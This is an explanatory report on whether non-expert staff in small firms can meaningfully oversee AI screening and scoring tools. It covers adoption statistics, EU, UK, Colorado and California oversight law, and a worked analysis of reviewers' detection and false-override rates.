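# Can non-expert staff in small firms meaningfully oversee high-risk AI decisions?

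## What does the overseer of an AI system in a small firm do?

Many organisations use software to help them decide whom to interview, whom to lend to, or whose benefit claim to look into. This software, called a decision-support system, gives a score, a rank or a recommendation about a person, and a human then decides. Lawmakers increasingly count on that human as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act, for instance, treats many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk and requires a competent person to oversee them.

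The provider of an AI system is the company that builds or sells it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people, such as an employer or a lender. The overseer works for the deployer, reviews the system's outputs and may reject them. An overseer at a large bank who doubts a score can consult the risk department. A small firm, which has fewer than 50 staff under the EU's headcount limit, rarely has specialists to consult, and oversight falls to the owner, an office manager or a clerk. That person usually has many other duties and no training in statistics or machine learning.

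### One application, from the provider to the letter

For example, a company of 30 people might advertise for a bookkeeper and receive 200 applications. The office manager, who also runs the payroll and orders the supplies, subscribes to a CV-screening tool. The tool marks each applicant "advance" or "reject", and she confirms or changes the result. One applicant spent six years running a family restaurant and did its accounts and tax returns himself.

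The applicant's score depends on choices the provider made long before he applied. Older screening products counted keywords or fitted a statistical model to records of past hires. Many current ones use a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to produce language. The provider often rents this model from one of the few companies that make them, adds instructions (compare this CV with this advertisement, give a score from 0 to 100 and a reason), sets a cut-off and sells the package as a monthly service. The office manager sees a login page and a price, but not the instructions or the text the model learned from. She also does not know whether anyone tried the tool on applicants for bookkeeping jobs. If the provider switches to a newer model, the same CV may score differently the following month, and she may never hear of the change.

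When the man applies, the software first converts his CV to plain text, which can lose parts of it, such as a second column or a scanned certificate. The office manager can open his original file, but probably not the text that reached the model. The model gives him a score of 58, below the cut-off of 65, so the verdict is to reject him.

The overseer sees an applicant as one line in a list of 200, with a score, a verdict and a short reason, "limited accounting experience". She has no way to find out what the score measures. It could be an estimate of how well people like him do in the job, or it could reflect little more than how closely the wording of his CV resembles that of the advertisement. The reason doesn't tell her which, because a language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and a fluent explanation may not match what determined the score.

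She does have the CV, the advertisement and a knowledge of the job that nobody at the provider shares. If she opens the file of the man from the restaurant, she will find six years of accounts on the second page, and she can override the tool's verdict. But she may not open it. Suppose the tool advances 40 applicants and rejects 160. Reading all 200 CVs at three minutes each takes ten hours, and the company bought the tool to save that time. Reading only the 40 takes two hours, so she has little reason to open the rejected CVs, which include his.

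If the office manager confirms the system's rejection, the applicant gets a polite email. It contains no score, and he can't tell from it whether a person read his CV. The office manager notices a bad hire within weeks, but nobody tells her when a good applicant she turned away goes to work somewhere else. Lenders have the same problem, since a person who is refused a loan never has the chance to repay it.

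### Reviewing a case and monitoring the system

In all of this, the office manager is doing case review, which means checking whether one recommendation is right for one person. Oversight can also mean monitoring, which is checking many outputs together over weeks or months to see whether the system as a whole is working properly. People often call both "a human in the loop", but they require different skills and catch different faults.

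Suppose that 20 of the 200 applicants qualified abroad, and that the tool advances one of them but 39 of the other 180, or more than one in five. The office manager could read all 19 rejected CVs from the foreign-trained group and find each rejection defensible, because each CV has some weakness that a strict reader might hold against it. The pattern appears only when someone counts, and even then it could be due to chance. A tool that gave every applicant the same one-in-five chance would advance one or none of the 20 about 7% of the time, so the count is a reason to ask the provider questions but falls well short of proof. A firm that hires twice a year may never collect enough cases to be sure, while the provider can pool the outputs of all its customers.

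Some monitoring needs no statistics. If the tool advanced a fifth of applicants in spring and a twentieth in autumn for the same sort of job, a tally on paper would show that something had changed. But a tally would not have helped the man from the restaurant, because a tool that is right about most people can still be wrong about him, and only somebody who reads his CV could notice.

### Three ways for the review to go wrong

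A typical failure of case review is what researchers call automation bias, which means following a system's output when available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, the office manager has the restaurant CV open, reads that the man did the accounts for six years, sees "reject" beside his name and rejects him. She may reason that the software has picked up something she missed.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, means rejecting a system's output even when following it would give better results. Suppose the tool advances a candidate who turns out at the interview to have invented a diploma. From then on, the office manager ignores the tool's recommendations and picks people by feel, although its choices had generally been better than hers.

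Selective adherence means following advice when it matches one's own beliefs or prejudices and rejecting it when it does not. If the overseer believes that parents of small children are unreliable, she may accept without checking the tool's rejection of a mother returning from leave, then look for a flaw in the CV of another mother whom the tool advanced. This is probably the hardest of these failures to spot from outside, because she sometimes agrees with the tool and sometimes overrules it, as a careful reviewer would.

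Correcting one of these failures can also cause another. A stern warning not to trust the software might rid an office manager of automation bias but leave her with algorithm aversion, which may not be better for the applicants.

### How many small firms use AI

Official statistics show that small firms take up AI later than large ones, and that their use is growing. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used some form of AI in 2025. The share was 7.7% in 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence in Europe* on data.europa.eu, the EU's open-data portal. These surveys leave out firms with fewer than ten staff, so the 30-person company is in the smallest size class they cover.

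The Brussels Times' *EU SMEs climb in 2025, but AI adoption exposes a stark divide* (2026) reports European Commission figures on AI adoption by firm size. Ireland's national statistics office, the CSO, found almost the same gap between smaller and larger firms for 2025. *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), from Latvia's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, shows a wider gap a year later. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) gives Germany's figures for 2025, and *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026), from the trade site Retail-News, reports the federal statistics office's figures for 2026.

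| Firms using any AI | Small (10–49 staff) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | 17.0% | 30.4% | 55.0% | The Brussels Times |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% | 28.6% | 57.7% | CSO |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 28.8% | 62.9% | Centrālā statistikas pārvalde |
| Germany, 2025 | 23.1% | – | 57.0% | *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* |
| Germany, 2026 | 33% | – | 73% | Retail-News |

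The share of German firms with at least ten staff that use AI rose from 26% to 37% in a single year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The share rose by more percentage points among large firms than among small ones, widening the gap between them, but the proportional increase was greater among small firms.

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, including the smallest employers. In early May 2026, 19.8% of all businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. From December to May, use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but hardly changed among smaller ones. Dror Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts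 the same survey up to 9 August and shows little further change, with about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI. American and European percentages are not directly comparable because the questions and size classes differ. The American figures are also quite uncertain because the businesses that respond may differ from those that don't. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate at around 10% for the months in which the Bureau asked detailed questions about AI, though that still meant some 117,000 businesses.

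All these percentages cover any use of AI, so an office where someone drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to screen job applicants. The number of small firms with a high-risk system must be much lower, but the headline statistics do not include it. The nearest European figure comes from Ireland, where the CSO found that 6.2% of enterprises of all sizes used AI to automate workflows or assist in decisions, a category much broader than decisions about people. In the United States, Bonney and colleagues found that firms with AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), business strategy (45%) and IT (41%). The Census Bureau also asked about human resources, which was not in the top three. For credit, the only figure covers the whole finance and insurance sector, where 33.9% of firms used AI for some purpose in May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau.

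In October 2026 the EU published a Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized companies and mid-caps, the next size up. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% used AI or algorithmic management, meaning software that helps managers with tasks, schedules, performance or staffing. That definition includes software without AI, which may explain part of the gap with Eurostat's 20%. Some 36% used such systems to monitor performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. These appear to be shares of the users, since the figure for customer service, 47%, exceeds the 42% that used the systems at all.

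In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. On paper, then, nearly all of these firms already have human oversight. But the poll doesn't show whether those people read each file or just click "confirm", and companies have good reason to say that people decide. They were more candid about their doubts, with 49% saying they did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff and 48% naming lack of expertise as a barrier to wider use.

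In June 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published a guide encouraging small business owners to use AI in hiring, including for writing job descriptions and screening applicants. In *US Chamber of Commerce Releases AI Hiring Tools Guide for Small Businesses*, Corbeels (2026) notes that the guide does not address the legal exposure such tools can create. The guide relies on survey figures from LinkedIn, including one that 57% of small business owners believe AI can help them compete with larger organisations for talent. LinkedIn sells AI recruiting products, and the figure is weak evidence of how many owners have bought one.

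A firm may have an AI system to oversee without having bought one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of American firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, and that workers sometimes used it where the firm had not adopted it. An office manager can paste 200 CVs into a chatbot and ask for a shortlist. She writes the instructions herself, no provider sets the cut-off or tests the result, and the owner may not know that the firm has an AI system to oversee.

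### Why the evidence comes from hiring, lending and welfare

Almost no researchers have observed an office manager in a 30-person company reviewing a screening tool. Most of the available evidence comes from people who work with scores in other settings.

Studies of hiring are the closest match, because every small firm hires. But the recruiters and managers in these studies tend to hire far more often than the office manager does, and practice may make them either sharper or more careless than she is.

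Most small firms never lend money, but some do, including small credit unions, loan brokers and shops that sell on instalments. Credit scores have been in use for decades, and in one respect they are easier to study than CV verdicts, because researchers can later check the prediction against whether the borrower repaid, at least for people who were granted a loan.

Public welfare agencies provide the best record of what generalists do with a score over years of real work, because they produce audits, court cases and published evaluations that a private employer has no duty to produce. Their caseworkers are often generalists who know benefit rules and families but have no training in statistics, and who see a score on screen beside a file they have little time to read. The office manager in a small firm may well react to a score as a caseworker does. But welfare agencies have legal departments,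 written procedures and thousands of staff, while the office manager has no supervisor to check the decision and no colleague at the next desk who has seen the same odd score before.

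## What does the law require of the person who reviews?

Some laws require human oversight of automated systems, while others exempt firms from certain restrictions if a person reviews the decisions. The EU's AI Act requires a firm that uses a high-risk system to appoint a competent person to oversee it. Under European data protection law and California's privacy rules, the main restrictions on automated decisions apply only if no human played a real part in the decision, so a firm can avoid them by showing that someone did. Colorado's new law combines elements of both approaches.

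### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is about design, and it binds the provider. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to make it possible for the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
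- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A provider can meet some of these requirements easily, for example by adding a button that lets the office manager override a verdict. It is much less clear what the provider must do to keep her aware of automation bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording of the law, but she could read it every morning and still confirm rejections without questioning them.

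The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties in full. The second paragraph requires them to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The owner of a 30-person company can grant authority simply by saying so. Support presumably includes enough time to do the job, though the article doesn't define it. Competence is the hardest to define. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, links it to an adequate level of "AI literacy" and the ability to carry out the provider's instructions and the oversight properly.

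Deployers must use the system as the provider's instructions direct, and the provider may leave some of the oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If the manual for the CV-screening tool requires a person to read every rejected application, the office manager's ten hours of reading become a legal obligation, but she has far less to do if it only recommends spot checks. The provider therefore decides much of what oversight involves in practice, and it has a commercial reason to keep the work small.

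Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to its instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell job applicants and borrowers when such a system is involved in decisions about them. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them, which may help a small credit union but not a company hiring a bookkeeper.

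Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems in general, including a chatbot that staff use for emails. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, softened this requirement. Firms must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account their staff's knowledge and the people on whom they use the system. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. A small firm could probably comply with a short course and some written guidance, regardless of how much staff learn from them.

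Article 26 still requires the overseer of a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, so an employer could satisfy Article 4 by offering a course and still breach Article 26 by assigning oversight to someone who learned nothing from it.

Small deployers get no exemption from Article 26. The Omnibus amended several nearby articles but not Articles 14 or 26. Most of its relief for small companies is for those that build AI, which may file simplified technical documentation and scale their quality management systems to their size. For deployers, the European Union promised practical examples of how to comply with Article 4 and a questionnaire template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. A small lender that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness must do this assessment, but most private employers need not. However, Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own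 resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures, so a small firm need not create a new post.

The maximum fine does depend on the firm's size. A firm that breaches the deployer's duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and for small and medium-sized firms the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €3 million could be fined at most €90,000.

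None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Omnibus postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

### When the score is the decision

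The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to firms of every size. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

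Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions require human oversight to be more than a token gesture, since otherwise any employer could avoid Article 22 by adding a "confirm" button. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An office manager who confirms 160 rejections without opening a CV falls well short of this standard.

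The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while the lender made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally doesn't know how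 the agency calculates the score.

If a clerk at a small lender follows an agency's score nearly every time, the score is still an automated decision, even though the clerk signs the letter. The overseer's habits therefore matter legally, but the Court gave no override rate below which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies beyond credit. A credit agency compiles scores on its own account and sells them to many lenders, while the provider of a CV-screening tool usually processes applications on the employer's behalf, so the employer probably has to answer for the automated decision.

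### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new law gives organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

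Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. Scoring a job applicant is a clear example of profiling, so the more an employer relies on the score, the weaker its claim that a human decided. Ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

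The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, set out a fuller test in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, written under the earlier law. Reviewers must not apply the system's recommendations routinely. They must have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They must also weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account.

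This is a demanding list for an office manager with 200 applications, and she may be unable to do one thing on it, which is to interpret the score. She can weigh a 58 against a CV, but she can hardly say what it means if nobody has told her what it measures. In *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the ICO also reported on audits of companies that supply sourcing, screening and selection tools, and made almost 300 recommendations to them. A small employer could not have carried out such audits itself.

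### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces a 2024 AI law that never came into force. The new law covers technology that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking, recommendation or other output that people use to make decisions about an individual. The employment law firm Littler points out in *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* that this definition includes many tools employers used long before the recent AI boom. It could cover an old keyword counter that ranks CVs, though not an ordinary spreadsheet that a person has to analyse.

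The main duties arise only if the output "materially influences" a decision in an area such as employment, housing, lending or public benefits. The output must be more than a negligible factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or constraining the choice. An employer could easily claim that the output was one consideration among many, and a rejected applicant would have no way to show otherwise.

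The rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 put the burden of proof on the employer. They presume that a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the deployer looked at it before or while deciding, according to the adopted text quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* by the recruiter Staney (2026).

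The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output, and had the time reasonably necessary, the authority and the subject-matter expertise to do so. It can also point to a decision that went against the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it by producing evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no evidence to rebut it with.

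At the 30-person company, the office manager read the CVs of the 40 applicants whom the tool advanced. If she kept notes, her employer might be able to rebut the presumption for those 40. It has no such evidence for the 160 she rejected unread, including the man who ran the restaurant. The rules seem to require knowledge of the subject of the decision, here bookkeeping jobs, rather than of machine learning, and generalists often have that knowledge.

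Records of staff overruling the tool are less reassuring. An employer can use them to show that staff don't follow the tool blindly, but a manager who overrules it out of prejudice leaves the same kind of record as one who has read the files carefully.

### Review after a rejection in Colorado

Where the presumption stands, the employer must explain to the rejected applicant within 30 days what role the tool played, and the applicant can then request a human review. Staney reports that the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review, and that AI "may not assist" in it. The office manager would have to read the restaurant CV herself and could not ask a chatbot whether the rejection was fair.

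Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition of "meaningful human review", the reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision and must be trained to conduct the review. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. They also need access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data used to produce it and the principal factors behind it. The provider does not have to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

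The requirement to consider primary evidence would probably help the man from the restaurant most, because somebody would have to look at his CV. But he gets the review only if he asks for it, whereas the AI Act requires a competent overseer whether or not anyone complains.

The provider, which Colorado calls the developer, must supply much of the information. It must give deployers an understandable account of the tool's uses, known limitations and training data, with instructions for monitoring and human review where applicable. It must also tell them within a reasonable time about updates likely to affect the tool's outputs or performance. An office manager in Colorado should therefore be told when the provider switches to a newer model and scores may change.

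These duties apply only where the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for such decisions. If she pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking, the chatbot's developer may owe her no documentation. Without it, she would have no reliable way to learn the output's limitations or the principal factors behind it, which she must understand to review it meaningfully.

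An earlier draft of the rules, from August 2026, also emphasized an independent review process, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A company with one office manager may have no one to review a rejection except the person who made it.

An employer must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that could matter a great deal to small firms. The legislature did not define the phrase and instructed the attorney general to clarify the right by rule. If 16 of the 160 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the office manager would need four hours, which seems reasonable for decisions about people's livelihoods. If all 160 asked, she would need 40 hours, and the company would have a better argument for refusing.

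For now, the state can't enforce any of this. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued over the earlier Colorado law in April 2026, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended. In early December, Staney wrote that a court order keeps it suspended until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge, and that the adopted rules were not yet final. The start date is still 1 January. Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case, firms have 60 days to cure a violation, and applicants gain no new right to sue.

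### California and the question of size

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but cover far fewer tools. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently as a result.

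If the reviewer fails any part of the test, the tool counts as having replaced human judgment. The National Law Review noted in 2025 that the definition can cover even a basic credit-scoring system when it affects important lending outcomes without real human review. A business that falls under the rules must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An exception covers some hiring tools that assess only a candidate's ability to do the job, provided that they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

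California's test is in one respect harder for a generalist to meet than Colorado's list of rebuttal evidence, because the reviewer must know how to interpret the score. The office manager can show that she read the CVs and knows what a bookkeeper does, but to show that she can interpret a score of 58, she would need some idea of what it measures and how often such scores are wrong.

Few firms like hers will face the question, because California's privacy law applies only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan lists them as annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A company of 30 people would need more than $900,000 per employee to meet the revenue threshold. A small online shop with many customers might meet the second,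 and would then have to comply when it hires a bookkeeper.

Colorado's new law has no exemption for small firms, and it covers nonprofits too. The 2024 act it replaced would have exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from running a risk-management programme and making impact assessments. The new law dropped those requirements for everyone, which removed most of the paperwork that the exemption would have spared small firms. They must still give the notices, keep the records and provide the human review.

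| Law | What the reviewer needs | What the reviewer must do | Small firms exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Necessary competence, training, authority and support | Carry out the oversight measures that the provider indicates | No |
| GDPR, Article 22, with regulators' guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision | Consider all the relevant data | No |
| UK law, with the ICO's guidance | Authority and competence to go against the recommendation | Weigh and interpret the recommendation along with other factors | No |
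| Colorado, review after a rejection | Authority, training and information about the output | Consider primary evidence, without defaulting to the output or using AI | No |
| California | Authority, and knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | Yes, if below all three thresholds |

### Objections to the Colorado rules

Business groups have mostly criticized the breadth of Colorado's rules. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, complained that "non-de minimis factor" was a much lower threshold than California's and that firms would face different rules in each state. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, objected to one of two definitions in the August draft, under which a factor could be material even if other factors played a more significant role. It argued that nearly every model output in lending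 would then count as material, even where independent factors had driven the decision.

The lenders' objection has some merit, since a loan officer may glance at a score but refuse the loan because the applicant has no income. But the employer or lender, not the applicant, holds nearly all the evidence of how it reached a decision. If the firm did not have to prove that the score was unimportant, someone who did not see the decision being made would have to prove that it was important. The presumption also places little burden on a firm whose staff actually examine each case, as long as they write down what they looked at. Keeping these records is new work for an office manager, though a line or two per applicant might be enough.

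The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objected to the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on its behalf that the duties start no earlier than twelve months after the final rules are published, or at least be phased in. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapted. Crenshaw replied that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. Crenshaw added that the state had published no figures on the cost of compliance. The objection to the timetable seems strongest for small firms, which have no compliance staff to read rules that appeared six weeks before the start date.

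By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging the state to strengthen the rules. An EPIC lawyer also testified at the public hearing in October.

### How well must the overseer perform?

None of these laws specifies how well an overseer must perform. The AI Act requires "necessary" competence but gives no test for it, and Colorado requires training but doesn't specify how much or on what subjects. None sets a minimum detection rate (the share of the system's wrong recommendations that the overseer catches) or a maximum false override rate (the share of its correct recommendations that the overseer rejects). Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system's output comes closest to a performance standard, but an overseer's agreement rate alone can't show whether they comply. An overseer who agrees with the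 system 98% of the time may be defaulting to it, or the system may be very accurate.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare the relevant accuracy measurements in the instructions for use. The office manager may therefore receive a figure for the tool's accuracy, but nobody has to measure how often she is right when she disagrees with it.

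Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a numerical standard for reviewers. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. A quota of overrides would be easy to check, but staff would meet it by rejecting good recommendations. Technical standards may eventually fill part of the gap. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards without undue delay, covering both the deployer's obligations and the design of the system.

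Until then, a firm can comply with a weak reviewer as easily as with a strong one. For example, two office managers might have the same training and authority and spend three minutes on each CV. If the tool wrongly rejects 20 applicants, one manager might reverse 15 of those rejections and the other only two. Both would have looked at the evidence rather than just clicked "confirm", so both could plausibly pass every test in the table. The 18 applicants whose rejections the second manager upheld would struggle to find anything in these laws that required her to do better.

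## How can one tell whether oversight works?

An office manager who reverses 15 of 20 wrongful rejections is a better overseer than one who reverses two, but only someone who knows which rejections were wrong can tell which is which. A firm can easily measure the override rate, the share of all recommendations that the overseer rejects. The ICO wanted firms to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). An override rate close to zero is a fair reason to ask questions, but a higher rate isn't necessarily better, because an override can create an error as well as correct one.

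### Counting errors before and after review

In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong recommendation always corrects it, and rejecting a correct one always creates an error. Let *e* be the system's error rate, and let *d* and *f* be the overseer's detection rate and false override rate, meaning how often she rejects wrong and correct recommendations respectively. Then:

override rate = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)*·f*

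Review reduces the total number of errors only if *e·d*, the errors she corrects, is greater than (1 − *e*)*·f*, the errors she adds.

Suppose the CV-screening tool is wrong about 20 of the 200 applicants, so *e* is 10%, and two office managers, Ruth and Carla, each review all 200. Ruth catches half of the errors but also overrides 10% of the correct recommendations. Carla catches 95% of the errors and overrides 5% of the correct recommendations. Both override the tool 28 times, but Ruth raises the number of errors from 20 to 28, while Carla cuts it to 10. Someone who overrode the tool on 28 applicants chosen at random would have the same override rate and leave about 42 errors.

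| Overseer | Detection rate | False override rate | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Picks by lot | 14% | 14% | 28 | about 3 | about 25 | about 42 |
| Ruth | 50% | 10% | 28 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Carla | 95% | 5% | 28 | 19 | 9 | 10 |

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derived a formula for the range of results possible at a given override rate. Here, where the list contains 20 errors, 28 overrides could leave anywhere from 8 to 48. The researchers also proved that review must do harm if there are more than twice as many overrides as system errors. An office manager who overrides this tool more than 40 times has therefore made things worse, however carefully she read. An overseer who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones will not,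 on average, improve on a system that is right more than half the time.

Counting only the final errors can mislead as well. If Ruth took a course and afterwards confirmed every verdict, her errors would fall from 28 to 20. Her employer might conclude that the course had taught her to spot mistakes, when she had only stopped overriding verdicts.

### A better system is harder to oversee

Rearranging the inequality shows that an overseer reduces errors only if *d/f* exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 9 when the system is wrong 10% of the time and 49 when it is wrong 2% of the time. Carla's ratio is 19. If the provider improves the tool until it makes only 4 errors in 200 recommendations, she will catch nearly all of them but also reject about 10 of the 196 correct ones. Her review halved the old tool's errors, but it would raise the new tool's errors from 4 to about 10. To reduce them, she would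 have to reject fewer than four correct recommendations.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes that firms often adopt AI to overcome flaws in human judgment, then appoint people with those same flaws to oversee it. Even so, 98% accuracy in the provider's tests doesn't justify confirming all of a tool's decisions. The relevant error rate is the one for the firm's own applicants, and the tool may do much worse on, for example, people who learned bookkeeping in a family restaurant.

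The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad. If some errors are worse than others, the overseer's ratio must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e* multiplied by the harm of a false override and divided by the harm of a missed error. Suppose that losing a good applicant is three times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one, and that one in ten verdicts is wrong among both rejections and advances. The threshold then falls from 9 to 3 for "reject" verdicts and rises to 27 for "advance" verdicts. Ruth, whose ratio is 5, would do some good by reviewing the rejections but harm by reviewing the advances. The figure of three is a value judgment, and the applicant and the employer may well disagree about it, since the applicant loses the job and the employer pays for the interview.

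By this reasoning, an overseer with limited time should spend it on the rejected applicants. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on British employers in general rather than small firms, the ICO often saw signs that hiring managers did the opposite, considering high scorers and rubber-stamping the rejection of low scorers. A single override rate for all applicants can hide this. A manager who overrides 8 of the 40 "advance" verdicts and accepts all 160 rejections without review still has an override rate of 4%, which looks respectable.

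### Ability and caution

An overseer may fail to correct an error because she can't recognise it, or because she recognises it but hesitates to act. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed separating these causes with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people judge whether they have heard a faint tone. In oversight, the "signal" is an error by the system. Each file gives the overseer some evidence that the recommendation is wrong, and she overrides it when the evidence passes her threshold. Her sensitivity is how well she can distinguish wrong recommendations from correct ones, and her response bias is how much evidence she demands before she overrides one.

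The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* (unrelated to the detection rate *d*), the number of standard deviations between the average evidence in wrong cases and the average in correct ones. The standard deviation measures how much the evidence varies from case to case. If the evidence follows bell curves of the same width in wrong and correct cases, Ruth's *d′* is about 1.3 and Carla's is about 3.3.

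Suppose Ruth's employer warns her not to trust the tool. With the same sensitivity and a lower threshold for objecting, she might catch 74% of the errors, but she would also reject 26% of the correct recommendations, leaving about 52 errors in total. Asking her to be more cautious about objecting works slightly better. At the best possible threshold, she would catch about 3 of the 20 errors and add about 2, leaving 19. Changing how readily Ruth objects can't make her as good as Carla at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, because that requires better evidence or a better understanding of it.

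*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three preconditions for detecting a problem: the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The office manager doesn't have the information if she never opens the restaurant CV, and she may not notice it if she stops reading at page one. If she reads that the applicant did accounts for six years but thinks this doesn't count because it was for a family business, she has misinterpreted the information, and a clearer screen is unlikely to help her.

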